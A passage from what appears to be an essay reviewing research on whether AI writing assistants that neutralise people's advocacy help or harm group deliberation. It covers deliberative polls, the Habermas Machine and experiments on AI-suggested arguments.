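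The researchers measured each group's shared bias as the gap between its average first guess and the true temperature. Groups with a stronger shared bias earned less and made larger errors in later rounds. The shared bias also predicted a person's later error better than that person's own first error did (coefficients of 0.59 and 0.16). People in groups with a strong shared bias moved further towards the others' estimates.

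If two members guess 20 points too low and two guess 20 points too high, the average is right and everyone can see that somebody must be wrong. If all four guess 20 points too low, each sees three others who agree. The right answer was on the screen throughout, so the experiment somewhat supports Landemore and Mercier's warning that information may not correct a group whose members all lean the same way.

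The experiment is only a rough model of advocacy, because participants exchanged numbers and could not give reasons. The researchers also measured the groups' biases instead of assigning them. People underestimated high temperatures more than low ones, so some groups may have had both a stronger shared bias and a harder task. That could explain part of the link between bias and later error.

Another result is relevant to AI editing. In two of the three conditions, the researchers changed the estimates that people saw by up to 5 points. In one, each reader saw a separately altered number, and in the other, all readers saw the same altered number. Groups spent 10% of rounds clustered around a wrong answer when the alterations were separate, 22% when they were shared, and 16% when there were none. The difference between 16% and 22% was not reliable.

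When people share an error, their agreement can look like confirmation, whereas separate errors partly cancel out. By analogy, an assistant that distorts a letter before the writer sends it may do more damage than several assistants that each misread the letter for a different councillor. But if all the councillors use the same assistant, they may also share its misreadings.

### Balanced briefings for mixed groups

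Deliberative polls give people both balanced information and opponents. The organisers invite a random sample of the public, send everyone the same balanced briefing, and randomly assign them to small groups. Participants discuss the issue with a moderator and question panels of competing experts. They don't have to reach a decision, and the organisers discourage votes and shows of hands. Participants record their opinions in anonymous questionnaires before and after.

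In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues combined 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. Each group discussed several issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. The researchers scored attitudes from 0 to 1 and checked whether each group's average moved towards the end of the scale it started nearer to. A move from 0.60 to 0.65 would score +0.05 for polarisation, and a move from 0.60 to 0.55 −0.05.

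| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average polarisation | −0.022 |
| Pairs in which the group polarised | 45.4% |
| Average change in a group's mean attitude, in either direction | 0.092 |
| Average change in an individual's attitude, in either direction | 0.203 |

On average, then, groups became very slightly more moderate. The shift was slightly smaller than if five people in a group of 20 had each moved 0.1 towards the middle. People changed their minds quite a lot, but not consistently towards the extremes. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) reports a similar conclusion from a large field experiment.

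Luskin and colleagues take the lack of polarisation as a sign that participants weighed the arguments on their merits. That may be true, but if the lack of polarisation is the evidence that they weighed the arguments, the polls can't also be evidence that weighing arguments prevents polarisation. The polls don't show that participants reached better opinions either. Landemore and Mercier say the polls give "only the roughest of indications" of that.

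The polls also can't separate the effect of a balanced briefing from the effect of talking with people who disagree, because every participant had both. Luskin and colleagues say that researchers still need to vary the features of the design one at a time. If the briefing produced most of the effect, a council could post it to every household and save the cost of the meetings.

Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer came closer to separating the effects of information and discussion in a study of an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road called the Bloomfield Track. They measured the jurors' opinions before the jury met, after it had gathered information, and after its formal discussion. Nearly all the change came in the information phase, when jurors visited the site and heard experts. Three-quarters of the jurors rated discussion as the least important reason for changing their minds.

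Information alone may not fully explain this result. Landemore and Mercier point out that jurors questioned witnesses in that phase and talked to one another over lunch. They also knew that they would soon have to discuss the issue formally, which may have made them think harder. People who receive a balanced leaflet at home don't have these conversations or a formal discussion to prepare for.

In *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019), Feng Shi and colleagues estimated Wikipedia editors' politics from whether they mostly contributed to liberal or conservative articles. Teams with a balance of liberal and conservative editors produced higher-quality articles than teams that leaned one way. The link was strongest for political articles but also appeared for social issues and science. The balanced teams also had longer debates that focused more on the content on the pages where editors discuss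 changes.

All these editors worked under the same rule that articles must be neutral, so the rule can't explain why some teams did better than others. The opposed editors may have supplied something the rule did not. But editors chose what to work on, and an important article may attract people from both sides and also receive more attention, which would improve it whatever the editors' politics. The study shows that partisans can write a good neutral text together, but not whether readers would learn more from it than from the partisans' own essays.

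An experiment could separate the effect of having opponents in a group from the effect of reading balanced writing. It would randomly assign people to like-minded or mixed groups and give half the groups of each kind a balanced text. The other groups would get background material of the same length that made no case for either side. If the balanced text helped like-minded groups but not mixed ones, opponents and balanced writing would be substitutes. If it helped both kinds equally, a group would benefit from having both opponents and balanced writing.

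### Who gains and who loses from a neutral edit

On current evidence, neutralised writing is most likely to help when one side dominates and nobody answers it. Suppose everyone in a residents' group wants their street closed, and the group circulates six forceful letters before its meeting. If an assistant added the case against closure to each letter, members would read arguments that nobody in the group was going to make.

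Softening only the verdicts would still leave members hearing six reasons for closure and two against, so the main cause of polarisation would remain. It might help a little, because members would find it harder to see how committed the others are and so would have less to outdo. Deliberative polls discourage shows of hands for a similar reason. But in Isenberg's comparison, hearing arguments mattered more than knowing other people's positions, so adding the missing reasons should do more good than softening the verdicts.

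The same softening is more likely to hurt a group in which both sides are present and listening. Opponents would have supplied the reasons that a one-sided letter left out. Disagreement also kept the students choosing a pilot talking, and an edit that hides it may cut discussion short, because members who read six mild letters might conclude that there was little to discuss.

The difficult case is a group with a single dissenter. If five letters support closure and one opposes it, the group loses little when an assistant softens the five but keeps their reasons. Softening the sixth could hide the only sign that anyone objects, and if the edit also removed the point about ambulances, nobody else might raise it. An assistant usually edits one letter at a time, so it can't tell how many other letters take the same side unless the writer mentions it.

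## Can AI put back what it takes out?

An assistant that weakens a writer's case can also argue the other side, add missing arguments to a discussion, or question the writer before a meeting. In experiments, some of these uses have led people to mention more arguments and justify their views better. We don't know whether they make up for the lost advocacy, because nobody seems to have compared the conclusions of groups that read their members' own texts with those of groups that read AI-edited versions.

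### The nearest experiments

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) comes closest to such a comparison. In the study, 711 Americans discussed controversial political topics online in small groups. They talked for four rounds of three minutes and could change groups after each round. Some wrote unaided, while others saw messages suggested by GPT-4o. These were written either to assert the participant's own stance firmly or to find common ground with the rest of the group.

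The common-ground suggestions made the groups more mixed. Their score fell by 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher numbers mean that people mostly talk to those who share their opinion. The firmer suggestions did not significantly change this score, but with them the groups' opinions moved further apart than without AI.

This complicates the case for advocacy, because Mercier and Sperber's theory depends on people who disagree continuing to talk, and forceful messages may drive opponents into separate groups where nobody answers their arguments. Committee members can't leave so easily, though. Huq and colleagues also did not measure what arguments people used or how good their conclusions were.

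In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired people who disagreed about gun regulation. In some pairs, one person had an AI assistant that suggested politer or more understanding versions of their messages, and people accepted two-thirds of its suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation more highly, but participants' views on gun policy did not measurably change. The messages also stayed on the same topics, but a topic such as school safety is too broad to show whether a particular reason disappeared.

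A third experiment suggests that people may not use the disagreement an assistant offers them. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025), 680 Americans chatted in groups of five, most of them with one of four AI tools. All four tools made comments longer, but participants found the comments less informative and lower in quality with two of the tools. One tool suggested replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. People chose an agreeing reply 49% of the time and a disagreeing one 21%.

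### Arguing first and meeting objections afterwards

De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, apply the argumentative theory to AI assistants. They want people to prepare for a group discussion in three steps:

1. People think of their own ideas without AI. Their bias leads them to look for reasons on their own side, and they have a motive to defend ideas that are theirs.
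2. A language model helps them express their case more clearly and find evidence for it. It mildly affirms their position and does not try to change it.
3. The model asks probing questions and raises common counterarguments, so that people can improve their case before they face the group. It does not judge who is right.

People then argue with one another. De Jong and colleagues think a model makes a poor opponent in the discussion itself, because it has no beliefs and no stake in the outcome, and because people may defer to it.

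They ran no experiment, but other results are relevant to the steps. Dong and Yakura found that ideas stay varied when AI helps only with the wording, which supports starting alone. The second step is riskier, because a model that looks for evidence may replace a person's reasons with its own, as models often did in Kim and colleagues' study. AI assistance already makes writers seem surer of themselves, so affirmation might add confidence without adding reasons.

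In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested something similar to the third step. They assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policy questions, such as whether people should have to work to receive Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Before the discussion, each participant spent seven minutes either watching an unrelated video, writing answers to questions about their views, or talking to a chatbot. The chatbot stayed neutral and asked participants what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason.

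A language model then scored the discussions for qualities such as justification, respect for counterarguments and effort to reach agreement. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Writing alone did not detectably improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

The benefit came almost entirely from the 303 groups whose members disagreed. In the other 88, the chatbot made no detectable difference. It seems to have prepared people to argue with opponents but not to have replaced those opponents. However, 88 groups divided among three conditions could easily be too few to detect a small effect.

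Respect and agreement raise the scores, so the scores partly measure balance. They don't show whether a group reached a better conclusion. The model Gemma 4 was both the chatbot and the judge, so it may have given higher scores to messages that resembled its own, though checks against human ratings and another model supported its scores. Unlike the chatbot de Jong and colleagues propose, this one never helped people strengthen their own case.

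### Assistants that argue with their users

In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design assistants to challenge people. When they asked ChatGPT how a child could convince their parents to buy a new smartphone, it gave a strategy for persuading them. The researchers object that it raised no counterarguments and didn't ask how old the child was or why the child wanted a phone. When they asked whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it listed things to consider.

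They propose a conversation with four characters:

- The Socratic parrot questions the user's starting assumptions.
- The Cynical parrot tries to rebut the user's arguments.
- The Eclectic parrot offers other perspectives.
- The Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies.

In one of Musi and colleagues' sample dialogues, the user says that all their friends have new phones, and the Cynical parrot asks whether wanting to fit in is the best argument to give parents. Their evidence is limited to such dialogues with three models, and they don't report testing whether people reason better afterwards.

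The argumentative theory implies that ChatGPT's one-sided answer does little harm, because the parents can supply the other side. The criticism is stronger when the user is writing something that nobody will respond to.

Models can argue well enough to be useful opponents. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each anonymised debate. The model ranked sixth of the 21 debaters and won 51.2% of the time. That figure is probably a share of the raters' separate verdicts, since a share of 100 debates can't come to 51.2%.

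The model generally scored higher than people for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality. This partly answers Mill's worry that people who don't hold a view will argue for it weakly, but a model can argue well and still lack local facts.

### Adding arguments to a discussion

An assistant can also raise missing arguments with the whole group. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*. In two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, groups of four or five discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments and raised one that nobody had mentioned.

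In the first experiment, groups mentioned an average of 16.2 distinct arguments with the bot and 14.7 without it. In the second, they averaged between 16.2 and 17.4 with the bot, depending on how the researchers labelled it, and 15.4 without it. The bot raised three arguments per discussion, so a gain of one or two may mean only that people replied to some of them. Most versions of the bot in the second experiment also made people feel that the discussion represented different views less well.

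The bot could raise only what was on its list, which the researchers had compiled from a survey of 66 experts. A council could compile a similar list for the high street, but the list would include the water main only if someone told the council about it.

A model can suggest arguments without such a list, but those arguments may be less specific. In *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025), a tool processed the spoken discussion at a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability and simulated comments from affected people who were absent. Participants said the tool raised perspectives they had not considered, but they also found some of the comments too general and worried about relying on AI to imagine what other people think.

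### One statement for the whole group

The best-known experiments on AI and deliberation used a model to find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In the usual procedure:

1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
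2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A simulated election selects the best ones.
3. The members rank these statements and criticise the winner.
4. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members rank those.

The researchers compared the system with human mediators, whom they had trained and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI statement 56% of the time. The AI statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

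Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on the minority side from the percentage on the majority side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, as if one person had switched to the majority side in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

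None of this shows that the groups reasoned better, because the questions had no known answers. If a group agrees before it has tested its options, it loses the transient diversity that helps groups in simulations.

The statements themselves gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. Where members disagreed, the minority made up 29% of the group on average. Tessler and colleagues placed each text on a line between the two sides and estimated how much the minority's opinions had influenced the group statement. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. If majority opinions were at 1 and minority opinions at −1, this increase would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28.

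Members' opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. Readers can also learn little about a statement's reasons from its position on the line. "The council should think carefully about traffic" might fall near the middle without mentioning ambulances.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up essay, points out that designers can change how the system counts the simulated votes, for example to give minorities more influence. That would change which compromise wins, but the group would still receive a compromise.

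Some critics object to making consensus the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which used AI to write joint statements for political parties, raises a more practical problem. Each faction may recognise its view in such a statement even though voters can no longer see what the factions disagree about. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) asks developers to design for constructive disagreement and avoid premature consensus.

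Summaries of public opinion can lose minority views too. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models and looked closely at their summaries of 1,000 Americans' opinions on each of two topics, tariffs and AI. An automatic judge scored how well a summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were lower for the opinions of people who thought most Americans disagreed with them, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

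The researchers also used software to find opinions that differed most from others on the same side or theme, such as one person's argument that tariffs help restart public conversations about race. These opinions scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average, compared with at most 0.002 for opinions chosen at random. The gaps are small, and the judge's scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48). But this second kind of loss is more worrying for the argument pool, because a summary can represent both sides fairly and still leave out the unusual reasons on each.

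### Three designs for a writing assistant

When someone asks for help with an opinion piece, an AI assistant could keep the writer's stance, show the strongest objection separately, or merge both sides into one text. These options rank differently under the three views of group reasoning.

| Design | If biased advocates make good groups | If balanced writing serves groups better | If only the range of arguments matters |
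|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the stance | Best where opponents can reply | Worst for people who read only one text | Harmless if the writer's own reasons survive |
| Show the objection separately | Good if the writer sees it before a discussion | Good if readers see it too | Helps if nobody else has raised it |
| Merge both sides | Worst, because it hides who disagrees | Best for people who read only one text | Harmless if complete, but unusual reasons may disappear |

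Keeping the stance is harder than it sounds, since even the reranking method of Röttger and colleagues removed only about half of the exaggeration.

A writer who sees a separate objection can answer it, look for better reasons or give up a bad argument. Readers who see it get some protection from a misleading text, much as the judges of AI debates did, but many writers won't want to attach their opponents' best point to their own letter.

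Asking for the strongest objection could also make the pool more repetitive, because every resident's assistant might choose lost trade. A varied set of objections would be more useful to the council, which would need to publish them only once.

Merging is also hard to undo, which is a disadvantage on all three views. A council with 200 one-sided letters can ask an AI model for a balanced summary, then check the summary against the letters. If the residents' assistants have already merged both sides in each letter, the council can't recover the reasons the assistants dropped or tell how firmly the residents disagreed. Merging is therefore better left to readers. A leaflet may be an exception, since most people who pick it up will read nothing else on the question and won't ask an assistant for the other side.
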